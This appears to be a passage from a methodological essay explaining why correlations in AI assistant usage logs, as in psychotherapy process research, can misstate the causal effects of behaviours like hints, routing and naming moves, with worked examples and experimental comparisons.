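Here b is the benefit from each unit of the behaviour, g is the harm from each unit of need, and a is how strongly the assistant responds to need. The term e covers everything else that makes the amount of the behaviour vary, such as random variation in the assistant's wording. We assume that e and the noise are unrelated to need and to each other.

The analyst cannot see N, so he fits a straight line to a plot of outcomes against amounts. The slope of that line has the same sign as the correlation, and it equals Cov(B, Y) / Var(B). *Variance*, written Var, measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average. *Covariance*, written Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The slope follows in three steps:

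1. Substituting the equation for Y gives Cov(B, Y) = b·Var(B) − g·Cov(B, N).
2. Because e is unrelated to N, Cov(B, N) = a·Var(N) and Var(B) = a²·Var(N) + Var(e).
3. Dividing the covariance by Var(B) gives

slope = b − g × a·Var(N) / (a²·Var(N) + Var(e))

The fraction is how much extra need accompanies each extra unit of the behaviour. If students who get one more hint also tend to have 0.8 more units of need, the analyst's estimate of the hint's effect combines the hint's own benefit with the harm done by those 0.8 units. Econometricians call this *omitted-variable bias* because the regression omits need.

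Take a = 1, Var(N) = 1, Var(e) = 0.25 and b = 1. The fraction is then 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the slope depends on how much need harms the outcome:

| Harm from each unit of need (g) | True benefit of the behaviour (b) | Slope in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.6 |

More variation unrelated to need makes the slope more accurate. If Var(e) rises from 0.25 to 4, the fraction falls to 0.2, and the slope in the last row changes from −0.6 to +0.6. When the assistant's behaviour doesn't depend on need, as in a randomised experiment, a is zero and the slope equals b.

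An assistant that responds more strongly to need can produce a smaller bias. With g still at 2 and Var(e) at 0.25, the slope is −1 when a is 0.5 and about +0.06 when a is 2. If a tutor adds two hints for each unit of need, one extra hint indicates only a little extra need.

With a at 2, the tutor also compensates fully. Each unit of need lowers a student's outcome by 2 points and brings two extra hints worth 1 point each, so needy students do as well as anyone else. Only the accidental variation in hints, e, still affects outcomes. If the tutor became more consistent and e shrank towards zero, the slope would too, even though each hint would still be worth 1 point.

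### When each user has a best amount

In the model above, more of the behaviour is always better, which is seldom true of hints. Suppose instead that each student has a best number of hints and loses points equal to the square of the difference between that number and the number received. A student who needs four hints then loses 4 points if they get either two or six.

The table below shows six students under two tutors. The first tutor gives each student either one hint too many or one too few. The second gives each student one hint fewer than the first does.

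| Student | Best number of hints | Hints from first tutor | Points lost | Hints from second tutor | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Under the first tutor, the number of hints ranges from one to seven, but every student loses one point, so a line through the results is flat. Without any hints, though, the students would lose about 19 points each on average.

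Under the second tutor, the slope is about +0.55. The student who got no hints lost 4 points, and the one who got six lost none. The hints are exactly as useful as before, and the slope is positive only because the tutor now gives too few of them.

To see why in general, write the outcome as Y = c − k(B − N)² + noise. Here N is the best amount for the user, c is the average result of users who get exactly that amount, and k is how much errors matter. Let e now be the assistant's error, so that B = N + e. Then:

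1. Since B − N = e, the outcome is Y = c − k·e² + noise. It depends on the error and no longer on need.
2. If the size and direction of the errors are unrelated to need, Cov(B, Y) = −k·Cov(e, e²).
3. If the errors are symmetric around zero, giving too much is as common and as costly as giving too little. Cov(e, e²) is then zero, and so is the slope, however large k is.
4. Now suppose the assistant gives everyone d units too little on average, so that e = −d + u, where u is symmetric around zero with variance s². Then e² = d² − 2du + u², which makes Cov(e, e²) equal to −2d·s².
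5. Dividing Cov(B, Y) = 2kd·s² by Var(B) gives

slope = 2kd·s² / (Var(N) + s²)

For the second tutor, k, d and s² are all 1 and Var(N) is 8/3, which gives the slope of 0.55.

This is the algebra behind the claim by Stiles and colleagues that a positive correlation reflects the shortfall in a technique and not its importance. The slope is proportional to the shortfall, d, and is zero when there is none. But it is also proportional to the importance, k, so for a given shortfall a more important behaviour produces a steeper line. Other things being equal, a behaviour with an importance of 4 and a shortfall of half a unit has the same slope as one with an importance of 1 and a shortfall of two units. Ranking behaviours by their correlations therefore does not rank them by importance.

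The slope also understates how much extra hints would help. If the second tutor gave each student one more hint, the average loss would fall from 2 points to 1, nearly twice the gain the slope suggests. Most of the variation in hints comes from differences in need, and that part is unrelated to how well the students do, so it weakens the relation between hints and outcomes.

The zero correlation under the first tutor correctly shows that giving everyone more hints would not help, but it does not mean that the current hints are useless. An operator who switched them off because they didn't correlate with marks would do a lot of damage.

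The result depends on errors being unrelated to need. If a tutor never gives more than four hints, a student who needs two gets two and loses nothing, while a student who needs six gets four and loses 4 points. More hints are then correlated with a lower score, even though the second student would have benefited from more.

Need may also lower the outcome directly, as in the earlier model. If each unit of need lowers the six students' outcomes by a further point, the slope under the first tutor drops from zero to about −0.73. The self-image example from Stiles and colleagues is one such case.

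### Thermostats and other control systems

The same thing happens with a thermostat. When the weather turns cold, the thermostat runs the furnace harder, and the room stays at 20 degrees. Over a winter, the furnace's output varies a lot but the room's temperature hardly changes, so someone who had only the records would find no correlation between them. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) traces the example to the economist Milton Friedman, who used it to discuss central banks and the money supply.

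Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, studied such systems by simulation. The simplest one follows two rules:

rate of change of output = gain × (target − controlled variable)

controlled variable = output + disturbance

In a heated room, the output is the heating, the controlled variable is the room's temperature and the disturbance is the weather. The controller never measures the weather. It responds only to the gap between the actual temperature and the target. Kennaway ran the simulation for a million time steps, with a fixed target and a randomly varying disturbance, and obtained these correlations:

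| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | Yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Heating and weather | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, the room's temperature correlates with neither the weather nor the heating, although it has a direct causal link to each. The weather and the heating are almost perfectly correlated, even though the weather affects the heating only through the room's temperature.

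Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that this does not happen. They rely on *Faithfulness*, which Kennaway sums up as "no causation without correlation". The usual defence is that a cause could be uncorrelated with its effect only if several influences cancelled exactly, which would be a rare coincidence. The zero correlation in the table of 1,000 users does depend on such a coincidence, because the assistant must guide exactly 75% of the hard cases and 25% of the easy ones. A thermostat's zero correlation does not, and it persists when the strength of the controller changes or the data run longer, because a thermostat is designed to hold the temperature steady.

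This difference matters for explaining the near-zero correlations in psychotherapy research. Confounding alone would produce them only if, in study after study, the benefit of each technique roughly balanced the poor prospects of the clients who received it. They would arise more naturally if therapists adjusted how much of a technique they gave to each client's need, or if the techniques were useless.

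Kramer and Stiles describe a similar feedback loop in therapy. Therapists adjust to signs that a client is getting better or worse, so the outcome alters the treatment. The good-enough level model of therapy length also involves feedback, since sessions continue until the client reaches a certain level of wellbeing.

Kennaway's result carries over to usage logs only if the assistant brings different users to about the same level, because Kennaway's correlations are measured over time within one system, whereas a process–outcome correlation is measured across people. When Kennaway let the target vary as much as the disturbance, the correlation between output and controlled variable rose to about 0.72. Users who want different things from a tutor may similarly raise the correlation in its log. A tutor can also control an outcome only as well as it can measure it. If it can tell whether a student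 has solved the current problem, it may even out progress on that problem but not marks in an exam two months later.

When control is tight, measuring most of the disturbances may not reveal the effect either. In the simplest simulation, heating and weather together determine the temperature exactly, so their sum has a correlation of 1 with it. When Kennaway hid a tenth of the variation in the weather from the observer, the correlation between the temperature and the sum of heating and the measured part of the weather fell to 0.13, because the hidden part was much larger than the tiny changes in temperature that the controller allowed.

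Even deliberate changes can mislead in such a system. Kennaway points out that a candle placed near a thermostat cools the rest of the room, because the furnace shuts down. People can compensate in the same way. Stiles and colleagues cite experiments by Cox, Holbrook and Rutter, who instructed interviewers to use four contrasting styles with mothers of children referred for treatment. All four styles drew out similar amounts of information and feeling, because the interviewers and mothers adjusted in other ways. For instance, an interviewer told to ask fewer questions may leave longer silences for the other person to fill.

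### What a larger log does

A log of 1,000 users may seem small, and companies have far larger ones. Suppose that the assistant still guides 90% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones, and that the analyst calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference in success. In a typical sample of each size, the interval would be roughly as follows:

| Users in the log | 95% confidence interval | Contains the true effect of +20? |
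|---|---|---|
| 30 | −47 to +23 points | Yes |
| 1,000 | −18 to −6 points | No |
| 100,000 | −12.6 to −11.4 points | No |

Adding users narrows the interval around −12, which is the wrong number. *Some statistical memes which sound correct but aren't quite*, a paper on medical databases, describes such results as "more precise but no less wrong". With 30 users, the analyst would know he had learned almost nothing, but with 100,000 he would be almost certain that guidance does harm.

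Other kinds of bias have the same effect. In psychological experiments with few trials per person, measurement noise shrinks the correlations between people's scores. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* explains that recruiting more people then makes the confidence interval *less* likely to contain the true value.

A precise estimate of zero may be even more misleading than a precise negative one. If the assistant guides 75% of the hard cases and 25% of the easy ones, a log of 100,000 users gives an interval of about −0.6 to +0.6 points. An analyst could easily take that as proof that guidance makes no practical difference, because the usual objection to a null result, that the study was too small, doesn't apply.

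Recording more about each user, unlike recording more users, may capture signs of need, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In a simulation in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, the true effect was 2.05 and the unadjusted estimate was 2.8. Adjusting for the main confounder lowered the estimate to about 2.4. Adding further variables hardly changed it and made it less precise.

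### Which way the bias runs

In both the table and the slope formula, the bias is how strongly the behaviour goes with need multiplied by how strongly need affects the outcome. If either factor is zero, the simple comparison is right on average. The first is zero when the assistant gives hints regardless of how a student is doing. The second is zero when the assistant adjusts only to something that doesn't affect the outcome, such as a student's preference for short replies.

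When neither association is zero, researchers often "sign the bias", as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) puts it, by reasoning about the directions of the two associations. The comparison makes the behaviour look worse than it is if it goes mostly to users who would do badly anyway, and better than it is if it goes mostly to users who would do well anyway.

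The last row of the second table shows how much a log can overstate the benefit of guidance. When the assistant guides 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, guidance that adds 20 points seems to add 52. With the same split, guidance that did nothing would seem to add 32 points, and guidance that lowered everyone's chances by 20 points would still seem to add 12. A tutor could produce such a log by offering extra explanations mainly to students who ask articulate questions, if those students also tend to get good marks.

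Bonovas and Piovani give a medical example from eight Dutch hospitals, where some patients received antibiotics to prevent urinary tract infections. Overall, 3.3% of the patients who received them got an infection, compared with 4.6% of those who did not. But in the hospitals with low infection rates, 1.8% of patients who received antibiotics got an infection, compared with 0.7% of those who did not. In the hospitals with high rates, the figures were 13.3% and 6.5%. In both groups of hospitals, patients who received antibiotics were at least twice as likely to get an infection. Antibiotics looked protective overall because the hospitals with low infection rates gave them to 61% of their patients, while the others gave them to 10%.

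The antibiotics did not necessarily cause infections. Doctors may have given them to the patients at greatest risk within each hospital, which would make the drugs look harmful. If so, differences between patients made the antibiotics look worse than they were, while differences between hospitals made them look better.

Usage logs can have the same problem. Stuck students ask for more hints, but keen students, who tend to get higher marks, may do so too. The direction of the overall bias depends on which tendency is stronger. If an analyst has good reason to think the bias is downward, a positive correlation is useful evidence that hints help, because it appeared despite the bias. A negative correlation would not show whether they help.

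## How AI assistants adjust to users, and what their logs record

AI services, like therapists, adjust to the people they serve both during a session and from one session to the next. They also adjust in ways that have no close parallel in therapy, such as switching models mid-conversation.

### Where the adjustment happens

Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so two students who ask the same first question can soon get different help. A student who writes "I think I divided by x" will probably get a comment on that step, while one who writes "no idea" may get the whole method. A reply can also depend on a pattern across many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help the assistant detect risk from subtle or changing cues.

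Many services carry information over from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each account keeps its own chats, memory and settings. If an AI tutor has stored a note that a student failed algebra last year, it may start with a fuller explanation, before the student has said anything about the new problem.

Users also choose models for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI gave users of ChatGPT's voice feature the same choice of model and reasoning effort as in text chats, with the options depending on their plan (OpenAI, 2026). These choices can affect comparisons between models. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that the difficulty of a software project may influence both which coding assistant a developer uses and whether the resulting code works. A model that developers save for their hardest bugs may have a low success rate simply because those bugs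 are hard to fix.

Finally, developers change the assistant in response to what users do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a cycle in which the company studies real conversations and test results, trains the model further, and measures the results again. OpenAI estimated that one update cut undesired replies in several areas related to mental health by 65% to 80%. A log that spans the update therefore mixes replies from two versions of the assistant that behave differently.

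When an assistant learns from its users, one person's conversation can also depend on another's. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot that learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections, then uses those arguments in later conversations. It then behaves differently with people who use it in June than with people who used it in March, partly because of what the March users said.

### Routing repeats confounding by indication

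Some services use a *router* to decide which model answers a request. Safeguards can also make this choice. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. They sent three kinds of request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8: those about cybersecurity, most of those about biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competitor. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, and the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests.

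An analyst who compared the two models in these logs would be comparing answers about viruses and security flaws with answers about everything else. Opus will look worse than it is if the biology questions are harder than average, but it may look better than it is if the people asking them are experts who can make good use of an imperfect answer.

OpenAI has used a router for emotional distress. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Distress is then both the reason for switching models and a cause of bad outcomes, which is again confounding by indication.

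A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that a router correctly flags 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that, with the ordinary model, 20% of the people at risk and 2% of the others feel worse a week later.

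| | Routed users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 |
| Feel worse, if the special model makes no difference | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Feel worse, if it halves the figure for people at risk | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Most of the routed users are not at risk, because even an accurate test for something rare flags many people who don't have it. But 12% of routed users are at risk, compared with 0.015% of other users, so the special model looks harmful even when it halves the number of people at risk who feel worse.

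Comparing only people at risk would not solve the problem. The 150 the router missed probably expressed their distress less clearly than the 1,350 it caught, and their distress may also have been more or less severe.

It can also be hard to tell which users received the treatment. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT routes each message separately and names the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). One conversation can therefore contain replies from several models without any visible sign of the change. Anthropic does notify users when Fable 5 passes a request to another model, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not easily tell which model they were getting.

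The routing rule can also change. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), by October 2025 distressed users who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would go to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. An analyst who treated "routed" as one treatment throughout that autumn would be combining two different treatments.

### Users' words shape the assistant's behaviour

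Even when a single model writes every reply, much of its behaviour depends on how people talk to it. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. They had 111 people play the end of a game of Othello with help from a chat assistant, then play two similar endgames alone. In Othello, players flip each other's discs, and whoever has more of the 64 discs at the end wins. The researchers instructed the assistant to coach players but to give them the answer if they asked. They also gave it an image of the board and the best next move to keep its advice accurate.

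A panel of three language models then labelled what each message did. Players who thought aloud in more of their messages did better when they later played alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for solutions more often did worse (−0.22). Players also tended to do better later when the assistant described the position on the board (0.23) and worse when it named the best move (−0.24).

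The assistant usually named a move because the player had asked for one. An analyst who had only the last of these figures would not know this, and might tell the assistant to stop naming moves. The odds that the assistant named a move were about 13 times as high when the player's message requested a solution, so the share of replies that named one is partly a measure of how the player approached the game.

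Whether asking for solutions looks good or bad also depends on which game the analyst counts. Players who asked for more solutions finished with *more* discs in the game they played with help (0.38).

To test whether players' wording changed the assistant's replies, Li and colleagues took real messages and had a language model rewrite each one to alter a single feature. They then replayed the rewritten message with the same earlier conversation, board and assistant.

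| Change to the player's message | What the assistant does | Original message | Rewritten message |
|---|---|---|---|
| From asking about the next move to asking about the last one | Describes the board | 16% | 94% |
| From asking whether a particular move is good to asking for a good move | Names the best move | 46% | 94% |
| From asking for the best move to asking whether a particular move is best | Names the best move | 94% | 74% |

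Across four assistant models, the first change made the assistant 42 to 82 percentage points more likely to describe the board, and the second made it 18 to 55 points more likely to name the best move. An assistant's behaviour therefore partly reflects the user, to a degree that varies by model.

Li and colleagues make a causal claim only about how a player's wording changes the assistant's immediate reply. The replays could not show whether wording also changes how well the player later does alone, because nobody played on after a replayed reply. Players who think aloud may simply be those who pay close attention to the board.

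The researchers checked whether earlier skill explained the correlation. They adjusted for each player's first move, made before the assistant was available, the player's confidence in that move, and self-rated skill. This barely changed the result. But these measures did not predict later play even among 100 people who never had an assistant, so they are poor measures of the skill that mattered.

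They also tried using language models to simulate whole players. When these simulated players thought aloud, the assistant became more likely to name a move, whereas with real players it became less likely. Researchers who rely on simulated users to learn how an assistant responds to people could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

### What a model can respond to

A therapist may react to a pause, a facial expression or a tone of voice, none of which a written transcript fully records. A text-based model can respond only to its input: the operator's instructions, anything added from memory, the conversation history, and any files or images. It cannot respond to a student's tiredness unless something in that input indicates it.

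Two students with identical complete inputs therefore have the same chance of getting a hint from the same model, however much they differ in ability. Which of them gets one depends on the random numbers that the software uses to choose words. Jin and Syrgkanis's method for comparing models relies on the assumption that a model's output depends only on its input and its internal randomness.

The chance of a particular reply can in principle be calculated, because a language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, given everything before it:

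probability of a reply = P(first word, given the input) × P(second word, given the input and the first word) × …

A behaviour's *propensity* is the probability that it occurs in a given situation. Many different replies can contain a hint, so an operator would estimate the propensity of giving one by running the model on the same input many times and counting the replies that contain one. If 70 of 100 replies did, the propensity would be about 70%, give or take 9 points. Researchers can't measure a therapist's propensities this way, because they can't rerun the same session.

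If 1,000 students shared the same complete input, about 700 would get a hint and 300 would not, so their conversations would amount to a small randomised experiment on the effect of a hint in that situation. Analysts can also use known propensities to weight conversations that began from different inputs. In most logs, however, three obstacles hinder both methods.

### Why this seldom rescues a log analysis

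**Logs often leave out part of the input.** One of the Othello players typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and the assistant named a different square each time. The assistant was also receiving an image of the board and the best move, so someone reading only the transcript couldn't tell why its answers changed. Logs from ordinary services may also lack the operator's instructions, stored memories or a record of which model answered.

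A missing input causes confounding if it is related to how well the user is likely to do. For example, an analyst who cannot see the stored note about failing algebra might compare two conversations that look identical and conclude that a hint lowered the student's mark.

**Nearly every conversation history is unique.** Even if there were only 20 kinds of message, a ten-message conversation could unfold in about 10 trillion ways. Fresh and Shin warn that there may be no comparable conversations in which the assistant responded differently. Histories are most likely to repeat at the start of a conversation, when users have revealed the least about what they need.

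Analysts can instead group similar histories, for example by topic or by how many errors the student has made. But the groups have to reflect everything in the history that affects both the next reply and the outcome. Suppose one student writes "I don't get any of this", another writes "I think I lost a minus sign", and the analyst labels both "stuck". The model can distinguish between them and may give the first student far more help. The students in that group who got more help would then still be the ones in more trouble.

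**The model's behaviour may vary too little within a situation.** Any comparison needs *positivity*, meaning that each behaviour compared has a real chance of occurring in every situation studied. Operators can reduce the role of chance by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks words other than the most likely one.

Suppose the first word of the tutor's reply determines whether it gives a hint, and that at a temperature of 1 it gives one 70% of the time. It would then give one 98.6% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, and 99.98% of the time at 0.1. At 0.1, an analyst would need nearly half a million students with the same input to find 100 who didn't get a hint, and at zero every student would get one.

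Random variation in the wording doesn't help if every version contains a hint, and variation across different inputs doesn't help either. In the replays, the assistant named the best move in 94% of its replies to direct requests, but this figure combines many different messages. The assistant might have been certain to name the move in response to most of them and certain not to in response to the rest, with no random variation in whether it named the move for any given message.

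### Different histories and bundled features

Fresh and Shin state two propositions about why it is hard to find the effect of a message within a conversation. Their imagined experiment with the therapist, the troll and the rude chatbot illustrates both. The experiment would test whether rudeness changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions.

People who receive different messages usually have different conversation histories, which they helped to create. A troll, for example, is more likely than a therapist to receive a rude message late in a conversation. If combative people like trolls already have less faith in institutions, the rude message will appear to have reduced their faith.

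A combative person changes the history, which in turn changes the reply. This is consistent with the claim that only chance decides the reply given the complete input, because the complete input includes the history. Comparing replies to the same complete input holds the history fixed and so removes this effect, but the effect remains when all rude messages are compared with all civil ones, because their histories can differ.

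Fresh and Shin add that bias can remain even among people with the same recorded history, if the record omits something about them that affects the other speaker's next message. This is hard to rule out when the other speaker is human, but a model has no access to the person beyond its input, so the problem arises only if the record lacks part of that input.

The complete-input argument also applies only to single replies. The total number of hints in a conversation depends on everything the student wrote, so it still reflects the student's difficulties. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their assumption to single-round use for this kind of reason. In longer exchanges, the user's hidden state affects later messages and, through them, what the model writes.

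The second proposition is that a message combines several features. A rude message may also be more emotional, longer or less specific than a civil one. If people who receive it lose faith in institutions, any of these features could be responsible. Randomly assigning people to receive one of the two messages would show which message had the better effect, but not whether rudeness caused the difference.

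In the Othello conversations, Li and colleagues counted five kinds of assistant behaviour, including stating a general principle, asking a question and giving a hint, and the average reply contained about two. The correlation between describing the board and later success could therefore come partly from whatever else the assistant put in the same replies. Knowing the exact probability of each reply would not separate the effects of its different parts.

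### Adjusting to requests is not the same as adjusting to need

The responsiveness argument in psychotherapy depends on therapists mostly giving clients what the treatment requires. An assistant may instead give users what they ask for or approve of, especially if its developers trained it on user ratings. The Othello assistant had explicit permission to give answers when asked, whether or not the player would learn from them.

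Players' opinions of the assistant poorly predicted how well they later did alone. Players who scored at or above the median without help had rated the assistant less easy to use than the other players had (4.03 against 4.39 out of 5).

In two of the extreme cases that Li and colleagues examined, the player who rated the assistant more favourably later did worse without it. The player who kept typing "now?" strongly agreed that the assistant was easy to use and narrowly won with its help, but then averaged only 24 discs alone. The other player never asked for a solution, lost badly with the assistant's help and called it "not helpful", but then averaged 36 discs alone, tied for the best result in the study.

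An operator therefore cannot dismiss a negative correlation by assuming that the assistant gives each user the right amount of help. Naming moves may have been correlated with worse later play because less engaged players asked for them, or because players learned less when they were told the moves. The assistant named moves when players asked for them, so the fact that it named them is not evidence that players needed them.

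## Cases where correlations can be checked against experiments

Nobody has randomised whether the Othello assistant names the best move, so nobody knows what the correlation between naming it and later play means. For a few other behaviours, researchers have both a correlation and a randomised result, and the two seldom match exactly. An experiment can check a correlation only if both concern the same behaviour and compare it with the same alternative. Several apparent contradictions arise because the two results compare different things.

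### Comments on the patient's relationship with the therapist

In psychodynamic therapy, *transference* is the way a patient's past relationships affect how the patient feels and acts towards the therapist. A therapist makes a *transference interpretation* by commenting on this, for instance by suggesting that a patient who keeps apologising expects the therapist to be as strict as her father was. Several correlational studies linked frequent transference interpretations to poorer outcomes, although psychodynamic therapists regard them as a fundamental technique. The 1986 study by Piper and colleagues found no benefit from them either.

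Per Høglend and colleagues in Oslo then ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 100 patients with depression, anxiety or personality disorders to therapy with a low to moderate level of these comments (52 patients) or with none (48 patients) (*Manual for transference work scale*). Patients had one 45-minute session a week, for up to 40 sessions. The therapists had trained for up to four years so that they could give both treatments equally well (*Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions*). In the comparison group, they made similar interpretations, but about the patient's relationships outside therapy.

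On average, the two groups did equally well. *Treatment of adolescents with depression* (Ulberg, Hersoug and Høglend, 2012) adds that the effect depended on the patient. Patients with the most problematic relationships gained most from the comments, and women gained more than men.

The subgroup result suggests how the earlier correlations could have arisen. Suppose therapists comment on the relationship most often with patients who get on badly with everyone, including the therapist. These patients have poor prospects, so frequent comments would correlate with poor outcomes even if the comments helped. Anderson and colleagues found that interpretations are relatively common in subtly hostile exchanges, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

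The experiment also does not rule out harm from frequent comments, because Høglend's therapists kept to a low or moderate level and the worrying correlations concerned frequent use. The technique may also affect some patients even though the average difference was near zero. If patients with troubled relationships did better with the comments, the other patients must have done about the same or slightly worse with them.

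Hem (2007) reports Høglend's caution that controlling a technique experimentally may give different results from ordinary practice, where therapists try to adapt it to each patient. Høglend added that such control is nevertheless the only known way to study causes. Patients in the trial were assigned at random to hear these comments or not, so a therapist in a clinic who can tell which patients would benefit might get better results with the technique than the trial's average suggests.

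*The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)* (Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Oslo group's later repeat of the experiment with depressed 16- to 18-year-olds. Each of the 12 therapists treated patients in both groups, so differences between therapists could not easily favour one treatment. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, a rating of how well patients functioned in relationships and handled feelings and problems. On a standard depression scale, where lower is better, the groups' average scores were close at the end of treatment (12.8 with the comments and 11.9 without), but a year later they were 7.1 with the comments and 12.3 without.

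That later difference is encouraging, but it comes from only 43 of the 69 patients in the analysis. The researchers had hoped to recruit 100, so they may have missed a real difference on the main measure.

Raters who listened to recordings scored the therapists' use of the technique from 0 to 4. Scores averaged 2.2 in one group and 0.5 in the other, but they varied widely within the first group (standard deviation about 1.5). An analyst who correlated these scores with improvement inside that group would face the original problem again, because only the assignment to groups was random, and the patient and therapist together determined how many comments the patient heard.

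### Help in a reading tutor

In tutoring software, students who ask for more help tend to learn less. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined a related puzzle in the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud and helps them with difficult words. The program gives help when a child asks for it or when it predicts that help would be useful, so help tends to go to words the child can't read.

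Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *Does help help?*, estimated the effect of this help in three ways and got conflicting answers.

| Method | How it works | Estimated effect of help |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental trials built from the log | Compares later performance after help with later performance without it | Harmful |
| Learning decomposition | Fits a learning curve in which encounters with and without help can count for different amounts | Harmful |
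| Bayesian Evaluation and Assessment | Tracks what the child probably knows while estimating what help adds | Beneficial |

In the first method, the researchers constructed the "trials" afterwards from the tutor's records. Despite the method's name, whether to help was not decided at random.

Learning decomposition usually starts from a curve like this one:

expected errors = A × e^(−b × (B × encounters with help + encounters without help))

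Here A is the child's initial error level and b is the speed of learning. B is the number of encounters without help that teach a child as much as one encounter with help. If B is 0.5, a child needs two encounters with help to learn as much as from one without. But B could also be low because the tutor helps with words that children learn slowly, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

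The third method uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates its estimate of a child's hidden knowledge after each attempt. It separates whether help gets a child through the current attempt from whether it teaches something that lasts until a later one. Beck and colleagues found both benefits and judged this method the strongest of the three.

They have a good reason to prefer the last answer, since a fair comparison should account for what the child already knew. But the change from harm to benefit does not prove that this answer is right. A child's hesitation might both prompt the tutor to help and predict trouble with the word next time. If the model doesn't account for that hesitation, it will still understate the benefit of help. It could also overstate the benefit if its estimate of how quickly children learn without help is wrong. Choosing a method because it gives the answer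 the tutor's designers expected would be circular.

The same project ran large randomised experiments, but on a different question. In 2002–2003, hundreds of children, mostly in the first three grades, used a version of the Reading Tutor that chose the *type* of help at random whenever it gave help on a word. *Which Help Helps?* (Mostow, Beck and Heiner, 2004) compared the types by how well children did the next time they encountered the same word.

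These experiments can't show whether help is better than no help, because every encounter they compare included some help. If every type of help set children back equally, the comparison would give the same result as if every type had helped them equally.

An operator can learn from randomising the form of a behaviour, such as the type of help a tutor gives. In *Improving the Help Selection Policy in a Reading Tutor that Listens*, Heiner, Beck and Mostow (2004) analysed 189,039 of these randomised choices. They projected that children's next attempts would improve by 4% if the tutor chose the type of help to suit the level of the student or the word. Confirming this projection would take a further experiment comparing the new rule with the old one.

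The Reading Tutor also provides an example of methods agreeing. Zhang, Mostow and Beck (2008), in *A case study empirical comparison of three methods to evaluate tutorial behaviors*, compared two kinds of practice. In one, the child reads aloud with the tutor's help. In the other, Word Swap, the tutor reads aloud and the child spots the misread words. They analysed randomised trials in the conventional way, then applied learning decomposition and a Bayesian model of the child's knowledge. All three analyses agreed qualitatively.

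Learning decomposition, one of the methods that made help appear harmful, agreed with an experiment when researchers used it to compare types of practice. This is probably because a child's trouble with a word strongly affects whether the child gets help on it, but has much less effect on which exercise the child is doing, and none when the tutor chooses the exercise at random. The agreement is good evidence that the learning curve describes practice reasonably well, but weaker evidence that the curve can correct for a tutor that responds to difficulty.

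### Time spent with a chatbot

Correlational and experimental results appear to conflict directly in a four-week trial of chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

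In the updated report of October 2025, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. They also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The experiment randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic, and these made no detectable difference. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and heavier use went with worse outcomes. Because the experiment didn't assign the amount of use, it doesn't refute that correlation or show that heavy use is harmless. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so all nine combinations could have been equally harmful or equally beneficial without showing a difference.

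The lack of a significant effect also does not rule out small differences. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, a comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. This is a rough calculation that ignores any precision gained from people's starting scores. The comparison would usually miss an effect half that size, which could still matter for a product with a billion users.

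Causation could run in either direction between heavy use and the outcomes correlated with it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that when a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. OpenAI's companion paper on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports that people who were lonelier at the start tended to have worse well-being at the end, so early loneliness is an obvious possible confounder.

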